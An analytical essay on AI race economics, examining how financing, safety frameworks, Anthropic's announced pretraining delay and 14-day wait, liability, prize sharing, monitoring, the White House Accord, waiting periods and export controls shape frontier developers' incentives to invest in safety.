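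A company like Alphabet has other profitable businesses. If it can release a model late without endangering them, it can do more safety work than a start-up with the same technology and large fixed costs. This advantage would disappear if its managers believed that AI would soon replace those businesses, because losing the race would then also destroy existing value.

A financial cushion does little to help the losers if the winner makes their equipment, customers and staff worthless, so a cushion matters mainly in ordinary product competition.

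Staged financing favors safety work when the developer itself would keep something valuable after losing the race, an accident would destroy that value, and a bad test result can still delay the next step. It works against safety work when new money mainly adds competitors, or when a delay doesn't postpone bills and funding targets. For a young developer such as Anthropic, the contracts disclosed so far look closer to the second case, although its large cash reserves give it some room to delay.

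### Data on safety resources

The public data are too thin to test this judgment. The most direct figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The company estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing capacity for AI research and development from July 13 to July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research and development takes around three-quarters of Anthropic's total capacity, safety work uses 4 or 5 percent of that total, close to the 5 percent in both of Gan's models.

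This covers one company in one week, and Gan notes that it relied on best-effort labels. Computing capacity is also a poor measure of effort. Safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, as Anthropic cautioned in comments reported by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Researchers who read a model's outputs to look for failures might do important work with very few chips.

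Other figures are even less informative. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else. The breakdown has no category for safety, and Epoch couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to classify the titles of companies' research publications and tracks the share about safety. That share measures what companies choose to publish, and comparisons between companies are unreliable because Google DeepMind's list comes from an index of papers, while the lists for OpenAI and Anthropic come from company websites.

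OpenAI provides the best-known case of a safety budget that a company may not have honored. In 2023 it pledged 20 percent of the computing capacity it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it broke this promise, and it disbanded the team doing this research in 2024. It is unclear from this case whether financial pressure was the cause. But a company can usually cut an internal safety budget without paying a penalty, which makes it easier to reduce than a contract with a cloud provider when money or chips run short.

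To find out whether financing affects safety work, researchers would need the same measures from several companies before and after changes in funding. Testing time and the number of safety staff would be at least as useful as computing capacity. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures like the ones it published, which could eventually provide data over time for one company.

Even then, a falling share would be hard to interpret. If a new round of funding doubled a company's research capacity and safety capacity grew by half, safety's share would fall from 6 to 4.5 percent even though the company was doing more safety work. Whether the increase was enough would depend on how much more dangerous its models had become.

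## What AI companies have done when delay carried a cost

What a company gives up to wait is better evidence of how it values waiting than what its executives say. Executives can speak in favor of slowing down while their company gives up almost nothing. A promise to stop under certain conditions may require the company to give something up later, depending on the conditions. A company that postpones a training run or release can lose money and market position now, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced both kinds of postponement.

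### Calls to slow down together

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both said they would favor slowing down if their competitors did too. Neither gave anything up by saying so, because their competitors were far from slowing down. If they meant it, they seem to see the race as a coordination problem, which trust could solve, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma also has a reason to say this, since it gains if the others believe it and slow down.

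In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

In September, Amodei (2026) made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access, which may make a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't itself slow development. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which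 also means that a company can support it without giving up much.

OpenAI made its proposals in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A lower score usually means a more capable model. A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This would turn AI development into a staged investment with a safety condition at each stage. But the limits would apply to all developers, so OpenAI gives up nothing until its rivals agree to them.

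Even under an agreed limit, a company might lose less than it seems. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a perplexity limit but warn that companies could game it. They add that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. A company could use all of these methods as soon as the limit was lifted, so it would keep much of its growth option.

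### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading developers have published safety frameworks, which set decision points in advance. A framework specifies a dangerous capability and the safeguards a company must have before it takes the next step. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and during development too for one with "Critical" capability. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires an internal body to approve the safety argument before the company deploys a model that has reached a critical capability level.

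Both documents allow the companies to take rivals' safeguards into account. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's document states that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

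Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause training. Its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. The October 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the general commitment to pause with a narrower commitment to delay if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

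A company with a clause like OpenAI's might stop after a bad test only if no rival has already gone ahead, and the more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one has. But the clause might also make rivals more careful, because a developer that cuts corners knows it may free the others to do the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a similar threat makes firms keep pace with safety. Anthropic's condition has a different weakness. When several developers are within a few months of each other, each can believe that another is ahead, and then none has to stop.

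It is also hard to say when a test result is bad enough to stop. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. The decision would therefore rest on disputed judgments made under heavy pressure to continue. Adner and Levinthal similarly object that managers of exploratory projects can nearly always find a reason to go on.

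Dated safety goals avoid some of this vagueness but don't give a company a reason to stop. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a February 2026 goal to develop an internal method for finding holes in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as Anthropic's outside testers and ready by January 2027. Anthropic finished in October. This is useful safety work, but the goal didn't include a commitment to stop anything if Anthropic missed the date.

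The broadest promise is in Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Outsiders can't check whether that condition has been met.

### What Anthropic delayed

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last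 longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic will therefore have to decide in January whether to extend the delay, but it has to pay for most of its chips either way.

Anthropic also held back finished models. It paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, weren't good enough. It also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model and improved its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei calling such delays "costly". Postponing a release loses sales, but it may not slow research because the company can still use the model itself. Restricting internal use slows research without immediately affecting sales.

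Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. The commitment leaves Anthropic some discretion, because it will have to decide which models count as advancing the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities.

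*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work in recent months, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. Most of the first group came from the teams that train models and run them efficiently. Unlike the pretraining delay, these moves have no end date.

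Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells. But the company loses the extra revenue it would have earned by having the next model earlier. If that model would raise sales by 10 percent, a six-week delay would cost almost $800 million in revenue at the third quarter's pace of about $1.3 billion a week. The loss could be much larger if a rival used the time to take the lead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

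Anthropic can offset part of the cost of the delay by using chips that aren't busy with pretraining to serve customers or do other research. It was so short of computing capacity in the third quarter that it bought billions of dollars' worth at high short-term prices.

### How much time the delays buy

Delaying the start of one training run by six weeks may hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled such a delay in pretraining while other research and development continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that dangerous capabilities arrived a median of two to three days later in the model, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

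The estimate is plausible because the researchers keep improving their methods in November and December, and the January run can use what they find. A pretraining run is also only one input to AI progress, so delaying it by six weeks doesn't delay everything else by six weeks.

The 14-day wait received less attention but has a larger effect in these models. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model with superintelligence as the end point.

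| Measure | Milestone | Modeled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |

The wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new frontier model and the effects add up, but the effect is still limited because researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. Lifland's figures for the wait also assume that developers keep it up throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research, whereas Anthropic has only promised an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models remain. Even if all research stopped during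 each wait, the delay would total only 84 days.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The longest delay in the table is about a tenth of a year.

These figures measure only how long dangerous capabilities are postponed. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal and better aligned, the delay could reduce risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived just as soon as they would have without it. The delay is then better seen as an investment in safety before an expensive stage than as a way to postpone those capabilities. The company might still lose six weeks of sales from the next model.

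### What rivals could see

Rivals learned about the pretraining delay because Amodei announced it at the end of the month in which the run was supposed to start. They can't easily check that delay or the 14-day wait from outside. They can see that a company hasn't released a model, but not whether it is waiting for better safeguards or for cheaper computing. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who come from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, might be able to confirm such delays. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that auditors verify how companies use their computing capacity. Either measure would help rivals trust each other.

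OpenAI published its proposal for limits on the same day as Amodei's essay, but Pachocki had made a similar one a week earlier, so it probably wasn't a response to the delay. OpenAI was also proposing limits for everyone, not postponing its own work. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley wrote that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about the same amount in the autumn. If so, Anthropic gave up less of its lead than six weeks would suggest, and the two companies slowed for separate reasons.

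Amodei expects rivals to respond through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies often become more interested in the practice. This could offset what a company loses by delaying, but the effect would take months to appear. Days after the announcement, nobody could tell whether other developers would follow.

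### Other reasons to delay

Anthropic had good commercial reasons to do some of this anyway. Better security makes it harder to steal a model that could help its competitors. A release that led to a serious cyberattack could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. These motives are consistent with real concern about safety, but they make it harder to tell how much Anthropic would give up for safety alone.

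Anthropic might also have given up little by delaying. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that using such a public statement as cover would be so serious that somebody would probably expose it. That makes an outright lie somewhat less likely, but a company could truthfully announce a delay that came at a convenient time.

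An earlier case was similarly ambiguous. Anthropic initially limited access to its Mythos model and gave cybersecurity defenders early access. But *AI 162: Visions of Mythos* reports that Anthropic also said the model was very expensive to run and that the company was trying to make it more efficient before any general release. Either concern about cyberattacks or a shortage of chips might explain the decision.

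A coming share sale explains Anthropic's call for a pause in June better than its decision to delay pretraining in November. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called on developers to slow down or pause on June 4, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already raised $81 billion and been on the stock market for 11 days when it announced the delay. The announcement therefore could not have raised the price Anthropic got for those shares.

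Anthropic still had reasons to care about its share price. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before. Nolan reports that they rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. If investors had expected Anthropic to lose its lead because of the delay, the price should have fallen. But the essay also covered regulation, and rumors of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic had spread over the weekend, so the rise is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would do the company little harm.

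Reputation and politics are at least equally plausible motives. More than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. The essay also came shortly before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected the outlook for AI regulation to change at that point. A company that wants to influence the rules has more credibility if it has already accepted some of them.

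### How much to infer from one company

Most of these cases come from Anthropic in a single autumn, and Anthropic chose what to announce. Outsiders rarely hear about the safety steps a developer considered and rejected. Anthropic was also unusually rich at the time, so a developer running out of money might behave very differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't.

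The delay still counts against the view that competition makes waiting impossible for a company. Anthropic postponed a major training run without an agreement that its rivals would do the same, so it seems to have thought either that six weeks would not lose it the race or that the safety work was worth the risk.

Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that Anthropic would accept large losses for safety or only small ones. They might put the chance of the announced delay at 80 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second, since a company can have other reasons for a delay that costs it little. The announcement should then raise their belief that Anthropic would accept large losses from 50 percent to only 62 percent.

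Anthropic's decision in January could provide much stronger evidence. Suppose a rival has released a better model. Anthropic might have a 40 percent chance of extending its delay anyway if it would accept large losses, and a 5 percent chance if it would accept only small ones. If it did extend the delay, the same person should be 93 percent confident that it would accept large losses. If it started training on schedule instead, their confidence should return to about 50 percent. It shouldn't fall much lower, because Anthropic might have started on time because the safety work had gone well.

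## Policies that would make caution worth more

A company that delays a model for safety bears most of the cost itself, while everyone shares the benefit. Governments can change this by making careless developers pay more for disasters they cause, by reducing the losses from coming second, or by making every developer wait. They can also help developers see whether their rivals are keeping a promise to go slowly.

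### Making developers pay for a disaster

In Tan's race to deploy AGI, each player loses 200 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. Because the leader and the follower lose the same amount, the loss doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the May revision of that work, proposes a liability, P, that only the leader would pay. A player would then rather lead than follow when

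V > (I + (1 − π)P) / ((1 − 2S)π)

As before, deploying costs 10 (I), the probability of alignment is 0.8 (π) and the follower's share of the prize (S) is 0. Without liability, the threshold is 12.5. A liability (P) of 200 raises it to 62.5, the value at which deployment used to break even for the leader. A liability of 400 raises it to 112.5, the value at which a planner who counted both players' losses would deploy. The planner's threshold is (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, where D is what each player would lose, so the two thresholds match when P is 2D.

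Nobody could collect the 400 after a disaster that killed everyone, and even after a smaller disaster, a developer couldn't pay more than it owned. Tan therefore wants developers to put up the money before they deploy, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. A developer would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

This differs from the liability in the formula, which the leader pays only if its AGI turns out to be misaligned. A forfeit that is certain can be much smaller and have the same effect. A deposit of 80 would raise the threshold for uncertified deployment to 112.5, as a liability of 400 does, because a 20 percent chance of losing 400 is an average loss of 80. A certain forfeit also deters optimistic developers more. A developer that puts the probability of alignment at 0.95 expects to lose only 20 of a 400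 liability, so its threshold is about 32, compared with about 95 under a certain forfeit of 80.

The difficulty then lies in certification, because a certified developer forfeits nothing and is as free to race as before. If certification required a 0.99 probability of alignment, a race to deploy would do little harm, since the preemption threshold would be 10.1 and the planner's 14.1. But nobody can measure that probability, and Westover's objection that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a dangerously capable model applies here too.

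Tan concedes that no company or country could post a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that a leader might gladly forfeit its deposit in return for total dominance. Partial liability still helps, because each 100 of liability raises the threshold in the example by 25. Tan also argues that it would deter developers from risking extinction as well as smaller disasters, since the same misalignment could cause either and a developer can't tell in advance which to expect. This argument is convincing only if the work that prevents small failures also prevents large ones. A developer might fix only the problems that certifiers know how to find.

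Compulsory insurance is another way to make a company pay for possible harm in advance. In the earlier safety-step example, an accident would cost the company 400 and other people 1,600. If the company had to insure the 1,600, a step that made an accident 2 percentage points less likely would lower a fair premium by 32. The step costs 10, so it would be worth taking even for a company too poor to pay damages. But the insurer would have to be able to check that the company had taken the step, and would need enough capital to pay the claim.

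A government can impose any of these rules on companies under its own laws, but Tan's players are countries, and applying the rules to them would take a treaty.

### Sharing the prize

The threshold also rises if the follower gets part of the prize. To match the planner's threshold without any liability, the follower's share has to be

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D) = 40/90 ≈ 44 percent

At this share, the preemption threshold, the leader's break-even point and the planner's threshold are all 112.5. The necessary share rises with the danger but never reaches half. It would be 22 percent if each player lost 20 in a catastrophe, and just over 49 percent if each lost 2,000.

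Tan suggests that developers adopt a windfall clause, a commitment to share extraordinary profits, before anyone knows who will earn them. A dollar the leader gives to the follower has twice the effect of a dollar given to the public, because it makes following more attractive as well as making leading less attractive. The leader would have to give the public 89 percent of the prize to match the effect of sharing with the follower.

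Requiring developers to share the proceeds of AGI can weaken their incentive to win without making them less willing to take part. Suppose AGI is worth 150. Without sharing, the leader expects to gain 70 and the follower to lose 40. With a 44 percent share, they expect to gain about 17 and 13. The average is 15 either way, so a developer with an even chance of leading has as much reason to take part as before. But extra research that raised its chance of leading by 25 percentage points would be worth less than 1 with sharing, compared with 27.5 without it.

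That is how the policy stops the race, but it also discourages useful research and lets a player stop working and still collect the follower's share. A clause could limit these problems if it applied only to profits far above what developers need to recover their costs, and paid only followers that had built a serious competing system and met the same safety standards.

If the share were too large, each player would prefer the other to pay for deployment, and both might wait too long. Tan sees this as a useful margin for error, because delay only postpones the benefits of AGI, while a catastrophe could be permanent. However, people who die during the delay would never receive those benefits.

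The two policies can also be combined. A liability of 100 and a follower's share of one-third would together raise the threshold to 112.5, and both are easier to imagine than a liability of 400 or a share of 44 percent.

Companies could also share their research. In Gan's model of three AI companies racing for a prize, none could get ahead if each immediately published all its findings about capabilities. Each would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent instead of 75 percent. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, which brings back part of the race. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, would also read the findings.

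### Seeing what rivals are doing

Monitoring changes what a company believes about its rivals. In the base example, committing today is worth 20, and waiting is worth 40 unless a rival takes the project first. A company that thinks the rival is 60 percent likely to do so will commit. If monitoring showed beforehand whether the rival was about to move, the company would wait in the 40 percent of cases where the rival wasn't ready, and its average gain would rise from 20 to 28.

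But if the company thought the rival only 40 percent likely to move, it would wait if it had no monitor. With a monitor, it would commit whenever it learned that the rival was ready. Its average gain would rise from 24 to 32, but it would rush 40 percent of the time instead of never.

Tan expects both effects in a race to AGI. As long as monitoring shows that a rival is years from deploying, the leader can take as much time as it would with no rival. Near the end of the race, a player that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system before its rival deploys. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize sharing, so that players fear losing less.

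In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, shorter detection lags usually make restraint easier. Shortening them requires access to what happens inside companies, since a developer can use a model for months before the public sees it. Tan's suggestions include monitoring computing hardware and requiring audits by independent experts. Evaluators who work inside a company could probably notice a secret training run within days, but this would reassure rivals only if the evaluators could report what they found. A short statement on whether the company had kept to an agreed pause would be enough, and it wouldn't have to reveal how a model works.

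### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump published an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The chipmaker Nvidia signed it along with five AI developers: Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

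- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including in cybersecurity and biosecurity
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The one-page safety agreement between Trump and AI CEOs is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and Amodei called it "a start". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The companies will meet regularly to set standards, and under the text, the agreed steps could later become law.

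Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from speed as it did before. The audits might still lead to more safety work. If every company raised the share of its computing capacity spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The companies would offset part of the benefit by raising the share spent on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety work and a common limit on capability research, the chance would be 4 percent.

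Gan's model probably exaggerates the speedup. When safety research takes 25 percent of a company's resources and capability research takes 75 percent, nothing is left for serving customers. Companies in the model lose nothing by this because their payoff doesn't include sales, but a real company that had to pay its suppliers would be much less willing to give up that revenue.

The model also leaves out what might happen after an audit. A board could delay a release because of an auditor's warning, which would slow the company even without a rule about speed. Audits could also help rivals trust each other, but the accord does not require companies to publish the results. Gan makes a fair point that each company could still choose its own pace if the four layers became law.

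If the companies used their meetings to agree on a slower pace, they might face problems under competition law. Gan notes that US guidance calls for weighing the benefits and harms of qualifying joint work on standards instead of banning it outright. Gan's results support treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices, though they don't prove that an exemption would be harmless.

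### Making everyone wait

In November, Amodei proposed a law that would make frontier developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a wait of only 14 days.

A delay costs a company much less if its rivals face the same delay. If one company in the three-company race finishes three months after the other two, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 29 percent, which lowers the expected value of its business by about 7 percent. Receiving the money later lowers that value by another 0.75 percent. If all three finish three months later, their chances of winning don't change, and each loses only the 0.75 percent. These figures exclude any safety benefit and the companies' expenses while they wait.

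A test gate, which requires a developer to test a model before releasing it, has the same advantage. The safety step in the earlier example cost the company 10 because rivals could get ahead while it took that step. If every rival had to do the same work, most of that cost would disappear.

The United States has a weak version of a gate. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), an order Trump signed in June encourages developers to give the government and certain critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days. Early access can help people who defend computer systems prepare, but it does not really create a decision point if the developer is free to release the model whatever they find.

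The standard also has to be clear. In September, while Congress was working on AI legislation, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. If the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the test was easy.

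The most serious objection to a national waiting period is that foreign developers won't observe it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's progress stopped. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, or about a third of that year. On these estimates, the leading country could adopt the wait and stay ahead, but it would have less time for anything else.

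This limit makes a common rule much less effective. If three companies can finish at most 12 months later than they would in a race, Gan finds the best common rule leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 6 percent with no limit. Companies might also move their research abroad to avoid the rule. A government could discourage that by applying the rule to any developer that sells to the country's customers or rents computers there.

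### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

A regulator might want to promise both that the danger will stay low and that a rival won't catch up. Gan examines when both are possible, using the same scenario of an 18-month period of rapid progress with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. To keep the danger low, a risk ceiling limits each of three companies to a hazard rate of about 1.6 percent a month. To keep a rival from catching up, a deadline requires every level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months late.

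Without any safety research, the final model would carry a hazard about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve that hazard almost six times. If a company used all its computing capacity for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30, which is the original 18 plus 12. More generally, both promises can hold only if

a ≥ 17.2 / (18 + L)

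where L is the permitted delay in months and a is the productivity of safety research compared with the scenario's assumption. With L at 12, a must be at least 0.57. If safety research turned out to be half as productive as assumed, no rule could keep both promises.

A company can get fairly close to this minimum by doing much of its safety work first. In one plan, it devotes all its computing capacity to safety for a year. Its capacity quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original development schedule with 12.5 percent of its capacity instead of 50 percent, and use the rest for safety. The plan works if a is at least 0.69, and the chance of catastrophe is then 8 percent.

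Customers would get nothing for 30 months, which Gan counts as a loss of 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. A company like Anthropic couldn't survive this without a great deal of outside money. If the regulator is confident that *a* is at least 1, the loss falls to about 4 percent, because the company can spend only 7.5 months on safety alone and keep almost 40 percent of its later capacity for customers. Better evidence about how well safety research works would therefore save a lot of money.

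Pausing early is usually best. In this scenario, a 12-month pause that moves capacity from capability research to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if it starts immediately. Waiting makes sense if stronger models make better safety researchers and early lessons become outdated. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is after about nine months, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. After about 16 months, another month of pausing adds more danger than it removes, because a dangerous model is already in use and there is little development left to make safer.

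Gan also tests several rules in ten versions of the model, which differ in how safety research works.

| Rule | What a regulator must check | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing for safety and customers | How companies classify their computing | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| Pause, with freed capacity going to safety | That capability research has stopped and the capacity really goes to safety | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
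| Risk ceiling | The hazard itself, through outside assessors | From a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall |
| Using only older models for AI research | Which models the researchers use | From a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall |

Amodei's waiting period belongs to the last type, though it is much shorter than the 21-month lag in Gan's main scenario. This type does relatively badly because it slows progress most near the end, when companies are using their most dangerous models, but it is easier to check than a ceiling or a safety budget. A waiting period would probably do more good if developers also had to spend part of it on safety work.

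The disadvantage of a ceiling is that nobody knows how much delay it will cause. In the main scenario, the delay is 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 if it is half as productive and 52 if a quarter. Fixed computing shares make the dates predictable but leave the danger uncertain. A government that mainly fears a foreign rival might prefer fixed shares, but they are a poor substitute for a ceiling if its main fear is catastrophe.

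All these figures depend on one forecasting group's judgments and on Gan's further assumptions, including that companies obey the rules. They are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting the effect of any one policy.

### Paying for caution

A subsidy lowers the cost of a safety step to the company. In the earlier example, the step cost the company 10 and saved it 8, so a subsidy of a little over 2 would be enough. Some companies would take the money for work they had already planned, or relabel other research as safety work. But even if the government paid four companies and only one did anything new, it would spend a little over 8 on a step that saves society as a whole 40.

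A government could also pay for safety research that every developer can use. In Gan's model of the race, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept the same pace. But companies would speed up because the race had become less dangerous, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent.

Faster safety research has a better effect when firms respond to each other's choices. In the earlier example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can keep pace with safety if the hazard rate is above 5 percent a year, and won't all race if it is above 20 percent. If public money made safety advance three-quarters as fast as development instead of half as fast, those thresholds would fall to 2.5 and 10 percent. But Fudenberg and Koh find that a race can continue even if safety advances almost as fast as development, when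 the danger grows steadily as the leading firm moves further ahead of safety.

A tax on computing would slow everyone but wouldn't favor safety work. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that such a tax could make AGI more dangerous when there are only a few developers, because they would also have less to spend on safety. A discount on computing for safety research would be better targeted, if auditors could tell which research qualified.

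Public guarantees are a more expensive way to make losing the race less damaging. Suppose losing would bankrupt the company and destroy 60 of existing value, so the safety step costs it 16. A guarantee would have to preserve that 60 and pay the company another 25 to bring the cost of the step down to 7.50, less than the 8 that the step saves. If the company had a two-thirds chance of losing, the guarantee would cost the government about 57 on average, compared with just over 8 for a subsidy for the step alone.

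The guarantee would be good value only if it led the company to take many such steps. It could also attract new competitors and lead lenders to fund riskier plans. At the very least, it shouldn't pay out after an accident the company caused, because such payouts would give the company less reason to prevent accidents.

Suppliers could instead let developers defer payments for computing capacity during a safety pause. Deferral wouldn't help a cash-rich company much, since it would still owe the money with interest. In the case where idle capacity raised the cost of the step from 7 to 9, the supplier would have to forgive more than half of the extra 2, or let the company use the idle time later.

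Deferral is more useful to a company that would otherwise run out of money. Anthropic's commitments for the 12 months after September 2026 come to about $11.5 billion per 60 days. Deferring 60 days' worth for a year, at the 9 percent Broadcom charges on chip rent, would cost a little over $1 billion in interest. A short pause in research would require deferring much less, because Anthropic could keep serving customers.

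Suppliers have their own lenders to repay, so if every developer paused at once, many suppliers could run short of cash. A government could lend them money for a limited time. Developers could also negotiate a pause clause when they sign for capacity, with an outside evaluator deciding when it applies. The supplier would charge for this option to wait, and the developer could decide whether to buy it before committing to the contract.

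### Export controls

Restrictions on selling advanced chips abroad may give the leading country more time. If controls raised the permitted delay in Gan's scenario from 12 to 18 months, the minimum productivity of safety research would fall from 0.57 to 0.48. With a permitted delay of only six months, the minimum would be 0.72. Controls can therefore allow the leading country to set a strict limit on risk that would otherwise let a rival catch up.

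Export controls can also make the rival more hostile. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a country that is behind takes more risks when it is fairly capable and badly fears losing. So controls are most dangerous when they anger a rival without slowing it much, perhaps because it can rent computers elsewhere or make its own chips. A credible offer to share the benefits of AGI would make the rival less desperate, but such an offer is hard to make while trying to slow the rival down.

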